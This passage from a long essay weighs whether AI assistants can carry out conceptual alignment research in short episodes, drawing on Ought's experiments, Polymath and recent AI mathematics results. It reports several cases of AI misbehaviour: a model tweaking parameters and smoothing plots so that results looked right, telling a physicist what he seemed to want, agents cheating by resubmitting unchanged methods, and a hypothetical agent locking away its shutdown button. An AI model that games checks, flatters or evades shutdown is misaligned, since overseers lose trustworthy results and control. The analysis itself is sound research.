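Rohin Shah had predicted much of the outcome before anyone played. He expected the relay to take more than fifty times as long on one hard problem as he would need alone. He thought it was difficult to explain a problem even to a copy of himself who did not know the answer, and much harder with someone else. He was more hopeful about 45-minute problems, because a player could explain an approach in less than ten minutes. In 2022 he added that he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even on somewhat harder problems.

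Shah's distinction suggests that the key factor is the length of a turn relative to the time needed to catch up on earlier work. For many puzzles, ten minutes may be slightly too short and 30 minutes more than enough. Every turn in Ought's relay lasted ten minutes, so the results can't show how long a turn needs to be. The participants were also strangers of very different ability, so the relay is a pessimistic model of an AI system handing work to another episode of itself.

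### Reading and judging in pieces

While the relay was a chain, Ought used a web application called Mosaic to test trees, in which each participant saw one question and could pass subquestions to other people. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from organisations such as OpenAI and MIRI. They mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, usually in 90-second turns.

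Groups took at least one to two hours to answer a question that one reader could answer in five to ten minutes, and they finished only a few questions. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It also concluded that 90-second limits made people frantic, and that limiting how much text each person could read and write would better force them to divide the work.

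In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers in pieces and asked them to judge answers instead. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and the trees needed to produce anything interesting had become extremely large. The change also made the experiments more relevant to Carlsmith's main worry about conceptual research, that nobody will be able to tell good output from bad.

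Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the new design. Two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead, read a whole music review and gave different answers to a question about it, such as what the reviewer thought of the album. A judge, who could read at most 650 characters, had to decide which expert was honest and could ask up to six further questions. Both experts answered each of these, and another judge with the same limit decided which expert to believe. The experts could argue as they liked but could not invent quotations.

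By that autumn, more than 60 participants were working on these experiments for a combined total of over 150 hours a week. In one tree, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought had not yet shown that judges could reliably find the honest answer. It changed the rules so that the experts would agree on one branch to explore, and planned to test smaller trees.

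Ought (2020) reported one such test in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, each backed by quotations, and another expert picked quotations to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. A claim passed only if all its steps did.

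Judges who saw a claim with no argument gave a median estimate of 50 percent that it was true, whether it was true or false. With the full argument, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. It was therefore right on 34 of 49 claims, or 69 percent, whereas rejecting every claim would have given 51 percent. But Ought chose the scoring rule after seeing the data, and two other rules it tried gave 59 and 55 percent. Judges disagreed so much about the same step that the result depended heavily on how their estimates were combined. A simpler argument, with quotations but no smaller claims, did almost as well, at 65 percent.

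The mistakes are more informative than the percentages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". He meant immature adults, as a reader of the whole review could tell from several scattered remarks, including one that a member of the group had graduated from college. The other expert could not fit these remarks into a 200-character rebuttal. The judge needed no context from outside the review, but would have had to read most of it to see what the clues meant together.

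True claims were also hard to support with short quotations. A critic can spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film innovative without using the word "innovative", and no short quotation from them would show that it is. Researchers may face a similar problem when they try to explain in a short note why a whole approach looks promising.

The experiment was small, and Ought's employees wrote the claims to suit this kind of argument, so the result may not apply to other claims. Ought planned larger trees and longer texts, but a reader of *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, the forum post announcing the results, found no later report and thought the findings inconclusive. Ought went on to build a research assistant called Elicit.

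### A theorem proved in blog comments

Mathematicians had already tried a very different way of dividing up a problem. In early 2009 Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns a noughts-and-crosses grid extended to many dimensions. If a player fills any fixed fraction of the cells, however small, they must have filled a whole line, provided the grid has enough dimensions. A proof had existed since 1991, but it relied on sophisticated tools from other branches of mathematics, and Gowers wanted a more elementary one.

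Gowers called the project Polymath. Its guidelines encouraged quick, incremental comments instead of long periods of private thought, so a contribution could be one small observation or a question. Within six weeks he announced that the problem was probably solved. The group had aimed to prove an important special case by a method he had suggested, but ended up proving the whole theorem by another method.

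Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, counted more than 1,000 mathematical comments in seven weeks and notable contributions from 23 people. Gowers had expected dozens of people to stay involved and was a little surprised when the number settled at "a handful, all of whom I knew personally". Scientific American's *Project Polymath* put the core at six people, all professional mathematicians.

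Later projects followed a similar pattern. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (Kloumann, Tan and colleagues) compared Polymath's research projects with spin-offs in which volunteers solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many of the same people took part in both. A few participants dominated the research projects much more than the Olympiad ones, which suggests that people found it harder to contribute briefly when nobody knew whether a solution was within reach. Occasional contributors were still useful, because a single comment could send the others in a new direction.

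Although the comments were short, Gowers and Tao, another leading participant, remembered the earlier discussion when they wrote each one and could keep thinking about it between comments. Polymath therefore shows that mathematicians can divide a hard proof into small public steps when several of them follow the whole proof, but not that they could have done so if everyone had forgotten everything between comments.

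Newcomers came closer to that situation, and they found it hard to join. Nielsen's *Update on the polymath project* compares the project to an online chess match in which a large team of volunteers chose moves together. A late arrival to the match needed only the current position, and one player, Irina Krush, maintained a public analysis of the possible moves. Polymath's equivalent of the position was spread over hundreds of comments. Nielsen hoped that better summaries would let outsiders contribute without reading everything. The group had a wiki but still took until October to turn the discussion into a paper, several times as long as it had taken to find the proof.

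Whoever writes such a summary also has to know which comments matter. Kloumann and colleagues asked applied mathematics graduate students to pick out comments that participants had marked as highlights of the research. A program using features of the text did about as well as the students. If trained readers have trouble spotting the important steps in an unfamiliar discussion, a worker who inherits a long record may have trouble condensing it without leaving some of them out.

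Tim Austin did make good use of the public record. In March 2009 he released another proof of the theorem and called Polymath's work crucial to it. This is close to a newcomer picking up a written record and making the next advance. But Austin was an expert at the University of California, Los Angeles, where Tao also worked, so he may have learned about the project in conversation as well.

### Whether breaks help

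People also work with gaps, because they sleep, teach and do other things. Psychologists call time away from a problem *incubation*. In a typical experiment, some people work on a puzzle without stopping, while others take a break and return to it.

Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?*, combined 117 studies of breaks during problem solving and found that breaks helped on the whole. They helped more with tasks that call for many different ideas than with word or visual puzzles that depend on one insight. People also benefited more from a break if they had spent longer on the problem beforehand.

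A newer analysis of creative tasks, *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), found that breaks improved scores by an average of 0.393 standard deviations across 52 studies. This is a modest advantage. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who takes a break does better than about 65 percent of those who don't. Researchers disagree about how to spend the break. Some studies favour demanding tasks such as counting backwards, while many others favour reading or relaxing.

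These results are evidence against the idea that good thinking has to be unbroken. Whether they favour short AI episodes depends on why breaks help. During a break, a person might keep making connections without noticing, as Garrabrant may have done before his walk to work. An AI system that stops between episodes would not get this benefit. A break might instead help a person forget a misleading assumption and see the problem afresh. In that case, starting a new AI episode with short notes could help as much, or even more. If Wentworth's account is right, the person who solved relay problems by ignoring the shared document may have benefited in a similar way.

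The finding about preparation casts some doubt on the idea that a fresh start is enough. People who prepare more may benefit more because they have more bad assumptions to forget. But they may also benefit because they keep a detailed memory of the problem, which a stranger would lack. Nobody in the experiments spent years preparing, so the results don't show how this works over years.

### Problems that somebody had already posed

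All of these people worked on tasks that somebody else had set, and nobody had to invent a concept or decide which question was worth asking. A Project Euler problem has one correct numerical answer. The music and film reviews determined which answers were honest and which claims were true, and the mathematicians in Polymath knew before they began that their theorem was true. People who struggle in a relay to solve a puzzle whose answer a website can check would probably struggle more to define corrigibility, given equally short turns and equally poor notes. But a research assistant's episode may last much longer than ten minutes, and each episode begins with the same training as the last.

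Ought's participants came closest to inventing something when they looked for good ways to divide the judging. Ought had hoped that useful strategies would emerge as people played the game and learned from the results. Some useful tactics appeared, but many worked only for music reviews or under the game's particular rules. Ought concluded in its 2019 report that a few people needed to spend "concentrated time" on the problem instead of returning to it now and then, and it gave the task to its own staff.

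Ought based this judgement on experience rather than a comparison, and did not say whether concentrated time meant days or months. Its own employees had also struggled to come up with good strategies, and it thought that a background in probability and logic helps. Still, Ought decided that short, scattered contributions were not enough for designing the method itself, even though it had more reason than most organisations to want them to be.

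## What AI systems achieve by drafting, criticism and proof-checking

An AI model that resumes its own work may need much shorter notes than the strangers in Ought's relay did. A 2025 experiment shows that very short notes can be enough, at least when the problem has a definite answer.

### Reasoning in fixed-size pieces

Many current language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) limited each stretch of reasoning to 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 20 textbook pages. After each stretch, their software deleted everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning and the last 4,000. The model then wrote up to 4,000 more tokens before the next deletion. Over five stretches, the model could write 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens.

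They trained a small model this way on about 40,000 math competition problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. They also trained a copy that could see all 24,000 tokens at once. The model that worked in pieces did better than this copy on three sets of competition problems and at least as well on science questions and programming tasks. It also did better than another copy that had only 8,000 tokens in total, which fell behind by 5.5 percent, so the later stretches contributed something.

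The gap widened when both models could reason for longer than they had in training. The uninterrupted model stopped improving, while the model that worked in stretches kept improving up to 128,000 tokens. It needed as many as 140,000 tokens to solve some problems, which is about 34 stretches with 33 handovers.

The handover notes were just the last few pages of the model's reasoning, although training may have taught it to put what it needed there. Larger models mostly did not need this training. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, solved 161 problems from a graduate-level science set when it worked in stretches of 16,000 tokens, and 159 without a break.

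The software always kept the same amount of text, so reading the notes could not take longer and longer, as it did in the imaginary relay. But the kept text could leave out something important. When Aghajohari and colleagues cut the stretches to 2,000 tokens, with 1,000 carried over, the small model improved with training but did worse than with longer stretches. They also tried to make the method fail by testing it on crosswords, where a solver has to remember every word already in the grid. On 7-by-7 grids, two larger models did about as well working in stretches as without a break, but on 14-by-14 grids they did worse in stretches.

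A conceptual project may be more like the larger crossword. Each entry constrains the ones that cross it, much as a definition of "flaw" constrains a definition of "agent" in tsvibt's example, and a solver who has forgotten an entry can't tell whether a new one fits. But these models could record the grid only in their reasoning, and they might have solved the larger puzzles too if they'd had a file for finished entries.

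### How long is a long run?

AI systems that do research usually have such files. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which an AI agent rereads an instruction file at the start of every session, records its results in a single report and keeps a to-do list. The longest session without human intervention lasted more than 20 hours.

That figure is a poor measure of how long the agent was thinking. A screenshot of another session, taken more than eight and a half hours in, shows only 39,300 tokens, because the agent was mostly waiting for experiments to finish. Aghajohari's small model, after further training, used about as many tokens on an average competition problem.

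A long run can also contain handovers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes tests on a set of open problems in which a model can write up to a million tokens and, when necessary, compacts its earlier work by replacing it with a shorter version. If only the shorter version survives, each stretch between compactions is a separate episode, though the researchers running the test may still think of the whole run as one attempt.

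A cycle of drafting and criticism can also involve long episodes. The critic can read the whole history of a proof or only the latest draft, and the cycle can last minutes or days. Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research, drafts a proof, looks for faults in it and revises it. According to Zimmer and colleagues, it has resolved several open problems with minimal human intervention. This is evidence that drafting and criticism can produce new proofs, but much weaker evidence that the work can be done in short episodes.

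### Problems with a known or checkable answer

Aletheia also solved several problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute questions from their own research. The contributors have already found short proofs but have not published them, so an AI system cannot repeat a proof from its training data. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes using an internal model to attempt all ten problems, and notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

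The organisers ran four AI systems themselves in the second round. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The referees also judged novelty and clarity, and could ask for revisions to a flawed proof. This kind of review is closer than a computer check to how researchers judge conceptual work, but the mathematicians had already decided what to prove.

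Adamczewski and Bloom's test uses harder problems. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the hundreds of questions posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. For Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, he chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. An AI system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt, with a budget of $300 and a time limit of 72 hours.

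In the official run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models settled none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Astra settled five conjectures in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The table covers the official run and the further attempts.

| Problem | What Astra showed | Successful attempts | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
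| 1 | Sets in which all groups of numbers have different totals can be denser than Erdős conjectured | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | Networks that are close enough to two-colourable need at most three colours | 6 of 6 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from a set always involve many different primes | 4 of 4 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | 20 hours |
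| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 occurs as a growth rate in a problem about networks | 1 of 3 | 41 hours |

Epoch tried 56 of the other conjectures at least twice, for a total of 172 attempts, without a success.

These runs are poor evidence that short episodes are enough. Astra could work for days, save notes, keep a to-do list and hand subtasks to other agents, and the published times do not show how much it relied on any of this. In an earlier test on OEIS Open, a different collection of open conjectures, an agent with these tools was as accurate as one with only basic tools. So the ability to keep notes and delegate does not by itself explain success, though it may matter more on problems that take longer.

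We can learn more about private context from the repeated successes. All six attempts at problem 74 and all four at problem 126 succeeded, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think each set contains three distinct arguments. Astra therefore did not depend on one lucky train of thought. Everything it needed was in its training or the problem statement, or was something it could work out during the run.

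The low score may also understate what the models can do, because a model may find an argument and then fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the written version could cite.

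By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the published results into 372 families, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family covers a different problem, OpenAI published results on about 9 percent of the problems.

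Most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A system working in parallel can use several hours of computing in a few minutes, so readers cannot infer from this average how long the system worked continuously. Three hours of continuous work would suggest that many research problems fit into an episode shorter than a working day. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so outsiders cannot tell how much help they contained.

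Independent checking has only begun. About 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs, which anyone can run through the checker. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, after someone found a sign error, and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of those without Lean proofs contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) also reports that one mathematician could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems, so even a correct proof may be hard for someone else to take over and build on.

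Even a Lean proof may not support the paper that comes with it. In September OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean version did not match the written argument. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a reader of the paper could not rely on Lean's check of the code to show that the written argument was correct.

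OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, including a disproof of a widely assumed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain logical problems. Two of the people who proposed the limit in 1999 are helping to examine the disproof. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they and their colleagues stressed in an open letter that they are not certifying the result by taking part. OpenAI has so far withheld another of the three, a 1,147-page proof about the theories behind particle physics, while five physicists consider it.

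### A physics paper in 102 tasks

The clearest example of research in short episodes is a smaller, older project by Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard. He wrote a paper with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and Anthropic published his account of the work in March 2026.

When electrons and their antiparticles collide, they produce a spray of other particles, and physicists describe its shape with a number called the C-parameter. At one value of this number, the usual approximations stop making sense, and Schwartz wanted a better prediction there. He chose the problem because the methods were established and he was confident he could do it himself, so he could check every step. He considered it suitable for a second-year graduate student, because supervisors usually set well-defined projects at that stage.

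Schwartz gave Claude only written instructions and did not edit its files. He had first asked several leading models to produce the whole paper from one prompt, and they had all failed. He then had three models draft plans, which Claude combined into 102 tasks in seven stages. For each task, Claude read its previous summary, did the work and wrote a new summary in a separate file. The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours, so an average task took only a few minutes. Claude once crashed and lost its working context, and Schwartz restarted it and told it to do one task at a time.

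By the end of the third day Claude had a 20-page draft that looked professional. Schwartz then read it closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make graphs agree instead of looking for the errors. It had also dropped one source of uncertainty from a plot because the effect seemed too large, and had smoothed the curve.

The worst mistake was in the central formula, which divides the calculation into parts that physicists can work out separately. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. Every later calculation depended on the formula, so the error spread through the project, which is a risk when Claude relies in each episode on notes from the previous one. Schwartz did not notice the error at first and needed hours to confirm it. He then explained it to Claude in two sentences, and Claude derived the missing part and corrected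 the results.

Better notes would have prevented some of the other errors. For example, Claude sometimes put formulas into the paper that did not match its own task files, and Schwartz had to tell it to compare them one by one. But when the project used unusual conventions, Claude kept returning to the textbook versions, even though it had written down the right ones and that information had survived the handover.

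More time on a single question did not reliably help either. When Schwartz pressed Claude to think hard, it would eventually give the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it had a good reason. He had more success asking GPT and Gemini to check Claude's calculations. The models caught many of each other's mistakes, but in a few cases all three missed the same terms. Models with similar training may miss the same errors, which would be harder to detect in a field with fewer standard checks than physics.

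The work took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. Short tasks linked by written summaries can evidently be enough to complete a long technical calculation and produce a publishable result. But Schwartz, unlike the assistant, kept his memory throughout. He remembered what had gone wrong, decided which checks to run and knew from long experience which results looked suspicious. His paper therefore supports the view that the assistant can work in short episodes, but leaves open whether the supervisor's work could be divided in the same way. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, since he finished the project about eight months before Epoch tested Astra.

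### Choosing what to prove

Schwartz thinks current models are creative but lack "taste", a sense of which ideas will lead somewhere. Adamczewski and Bloom likewise say their test measures whether an AI system can solve problems, not whether it can find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to formulate his key lemmas than to prove them.

Several mathematicians suggested that OpenAI's model had itself come up with some of the problems in the company's manuscripts. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of these questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this. However, many new questions in mathematics are variations on old ones and use existing definitions. Inventing such a question takes some judgement but does not require making a vague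 idea precise.

Some AI proofs seem to contain new ideas. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a mathematician who praised the "original ingenious ideas" behind the result about points one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says this result has already inspired further work. But novelty is hard to judge quickly. Scientific American reports that experts who read the ten results OpenAI announced in August found that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

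Schwartz's central formula, once corrected, comes closer to a tool that experts have adopted. He says physicists are reading and using the paper, and that new formulas of this kind are rare. Claude derived the formula, but it was working within an established theory and Schwartz had already told it what was missing.

A proof and a useful way of seeing it can come from different sources, as happened with Astra's disproof of Erdős's problem 1. The problem concerns sets of numbers in which every group has a different total. In {1, 2, 4, 8}, the 16 possible groups have the totals 0 to 15. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest number is 7 rather than 8. Erdős conjectured that for a set of *n* numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra constructed a sequence of matrices with special properties to prove that no such fraction exists. While trying to understand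 the proof, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural. If other mathematicians build on the result, they may well start from his version.

People also had to decide what several of the Erdős problems meant. Where a problem was not well-posed, Bloom picked the version that best captured its spirit, and he reviewed the 18 Lean statements that an AI system had written for the benchmark. An earlier project, which tried an AI agent on 353 statements from Erdős's problems, shows why such choices matter. One of these problems asks about the "density" of a set, meaning the share of the whole numbers it contains in the long run. This can be the value at which that share settles, the highest value to which it keeps returning, or the lowest. The agent disproved the claim under the first meaning and proved it under the second, while the third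 version remains open. Lean can confirm both results, but it can't determine which meaning Erdős intended.

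## How AI assistance has served conceptual alignment research so far

Researchers who use AI in agent foundations report smaller gains than the results in mathematics might suggest. Much of the work in that field is deciding what a question means, which was a small part of the work on Erdős's problems.

A collaborator of David Lorell, who helped to develop natural latents, described the pair's experience with language models in a 2026 online discussion. On a typical working day, Lorell tries to hand at least one thing to a model. The models have worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding a known fact relevant to the pair's work. Occasionally a model combines a few such facts into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has recently sped up their coding dramatically, though they find its taste mediocre and would not let it write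 their research code unsupervised.

The models were almost always useless for anything novel. They strung together words that sounded relevant but made no sense. Two newer models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, were clearly better at the things earlier models already did fairly well, but tests of whether they were any better at novel work were still under way.

This is one team's impression, and it doesn't show how much of their thinking the two researchers explained to a model before asking for help. Asking for a new idea may require a researcher to explain something she has only half worked out, which is usually unnecessary when she asks for a known fact. The models may have lacked the ability to help, the context, or both.

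Carlsmith was more positive in 2025. He found the leading models helpful for thinking through conceptual questions and considered them better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. The two reports are compatible. A philosopher can ignore a discussion partner's bad suggestions and still benefit from an occasional good one, but someone who needs a correct new definition gets little from a model that is only occasionally right, unless they can quickly tell when it is right.

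### Two months of "vibe research"

*what comes with cheap math*, a forum post, describes a researcher's project with Anson Berns on trust between logical inductors. They use logical induction to model both human scientific and philosophical progress and AI systems that improve over time, which makes the question of when people can justifiably trust an AI system a mathematical one. They adapted a criterion of trustworthiness from existing work on deferring to experts to this setting. Berns concentrated on negative results and the researcher on positive ones.

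Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the work, with instructions to verify everything in Lean. After two months, the researcher had not read the Lean proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems. Instead, the researcher studied the ordinary written proofs and questioned the AI about whether the Lean code formalised the written claims. This exposed a big gap between the two several times, and the researcher expects more remain.

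The pair talk once a week and also exchange AI-written summaries and the raw transcripts of their AI chats. Each can then have a model write a new summary of the transcripts, focused on whatever they are most curious about. In Ought's relay and in Polymath, whoever condensed the record had to guess what later readers would need, but here the reader can decide, and can go back to the transcript when a summary leaves something out. The researcher has also published the transcripts, summaries and meeting recordings so that other people can continue the project. If a stranger uses them to make the next advance, that will be evidence that the work doesn't depend on private context.

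The researcher was not confident that this was faster than working without AI. The chats shifted the researcher's attention from the mathematics to the intuitions behind it, and with Opus 4.8 it felt newly possible to keep making progress. But the results accumulated faster than the researcher could understand them. By the time of the post, the researcher had spent a couple of weeks going through them more slowly and expected to need at least two more weeks to produce a human-written rough draft.

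Terence Tao, a leading participant in Polymath, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that his current papers would take five times as long to write without AI, but that without it he would include less code and fewer pictures. He still solves the hardest part of a problem with pen and paper, and he said AI makes his papers "richer and broader, but not necessarily deeper".

### What Lean certifies and what it leaves open

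Lean verifies only that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions as written. People have to judge whether the definitions fit the intended idea, as with the meanings of "density" in Erdős's problem.

Suppose a researcher wants to formalise one part of corrigibility, that an agent shuts down when someone presses its button. She calls an agent *obedient* if, in every situation *s*,

pressed(*s*) → stopped(*s*).

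In formal logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Suppose an agent locks its button in a safe so that nobody can ever press it. Then pressed(*s*) is false in every situation, so the agent is obedient by this definition. An AI assistant could prove this theorem and Lean would accept the proof, even though the agent does what the researcher wanted to prevent.

The assistant could also fail in ways unrelated to her definition. To make a proof work, it might assume that the agent never learns anything new, then leave this assumption out of the English summary. Or it might make contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. Lean will accept these proofs too. Readers may notice the extra assumption, but only if they examine the formal statement.

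Lean can help test a definition if the researcher thinks of the right case for it to exclude. She could ask for a proof that an agent that locks away its button is *not* obedient. The assistant would fail, and could prove the opposite, which would show her that the definition needs another condition. This is much like Christiano's game of proposals and counterexamples, and each test fits easily into a short episode.

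In the trust project, the researcher has to check three things that Lean cannot: whether the formal statements match the written explanations, whether the explanations match the intended intuitions, and whether those intuitions match reality. The post describes several gaps between the intuitions and reality that even flawless Lean proofs would not reveal. For example, the agents in the model take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the model leaves out self-fulfilling predictions.

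Proofs that are easy to produce also make other people's conceptual work harder to judge. An impressive mathematical model used to be some evidence that its author had thought hard about the subject, because building one took a lot of effort. The post argues that this evidence is now weaker, since an AI assistant will try to formalise whatever a person asks for.

### Ten failures that a benchmark can measure

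AI assistants have done much better where existing tests define success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models that such tests can measure, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and complying with disguised harmful requests. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to find ways to train small models to misbehave less without making them significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

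The agents' score depended on how far a method closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. If a model scores 60 percent on a test and training raises this to 70, the method has closed a quarter of the gap. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of this measure across three to five tests, so a method that did nothing on one test scored zero even if it helped on the others.

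Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a literature survey and the other agents' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes and posted the score. The next round began in a fresh session, with a memory file of what that agent had already tried. The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods per problem, so a round averaged about an hour and a half if they used the full 48 hours.

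The agents improved the models on all ten problems, including on tests they had never seen. This is good evidence that agents can carry out a research project through a series of short sessions when the notes passed between them are good. The agents also benefited from each other's notes. In a test on sycophancy, removing the shared forum reduced the share of the gap closed from 23.3 to 17.1 percent, though this compares only one run with the forum and one without.

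But a project like this needs to carry unusually little information from one session to the next, mainly each method, its code and its score. Later sessions don't need a record of why an idea first seemed promising, because the score measures how well it worked.

The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced alignment researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which the researchers submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of many noisy scores, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

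In 30 further runs, which bear more closely on the question of private context, the agents started from an experienced researcher's written idea. They did about as well as agents that chose their own direction, so the written ideas added little on these problems. But the agents received only what the researchers had written down, and the experiment doesn't show how well the researchers would have done if they had kept working on their ideas themselves.

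Novel ideas weren't especially scarce either. Two extra agents were limited to methods that an AI judge rated as sufficiently novel, and their winning methods got higher novelty ratings than the human ideas for the same problems. In a separate audit of the trained models' behaviour, the novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy. An agent can apparently produce unusual ideas on request, but somebody still needs a way to tell which are good.

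Even with a fixed score, the agents needed monitoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

An agent that does well on benchmarks may not be useful to researchers. The alignment team at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact built an automated system to speed up its own research. According to the team's *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026), the system did not prove valuable for that purpose, though it helped the team collect examples of how automated research fails.

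### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that no benchmark could settle. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting shifts in the data given to a model that analyses tables. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. One of each paper's original authors then graded the result as if it were a conference submission.

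The agents got 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They had done all the engineering, from repairing computing environments to running hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the original authors' early ideas.

The agents ran into trouble when they tested those hypotheses. They began with their most ambitious ideas, tried them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the table model and concluded that no internal signal would help, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

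A longer run would probably not have fixed this. Both agents had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their money for model use unspent. The length of the runs may even have caused some of the trouble. The agents drifted from explicit instructions, such as the nine-page limit, and rereading them in a fresh session might have helped.

The agents could also send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The reviewer raised many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to rethink the research. This is a weakness in the cycle of drafting and criticism, because the next worker can receive a list of correct objections without learning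 which of them should end the project.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. They plan to test newer models. Both projects were experimental, so the agents could have run a larger experiment and found that they had given up too early, but an agent trying to define corrigibility would have no such experiment to run.

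### Tasks that people judge badly

Nguyen and his fellow reviewer easily saw that the papers were poor. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried about research whose faults reviewers miss. Their argument applies even if no AI system is deliberately sabotaging the research.

They call a task *crisp* if experts can verify success and reliably agree on it, as with a mathematical proof, and *fuzzy* if it has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. Other fuzzy tasks are *hard to supervise*, because people's judgement of the answers is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed, without evidence, that light travelled through an invisible substance called the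 aether.

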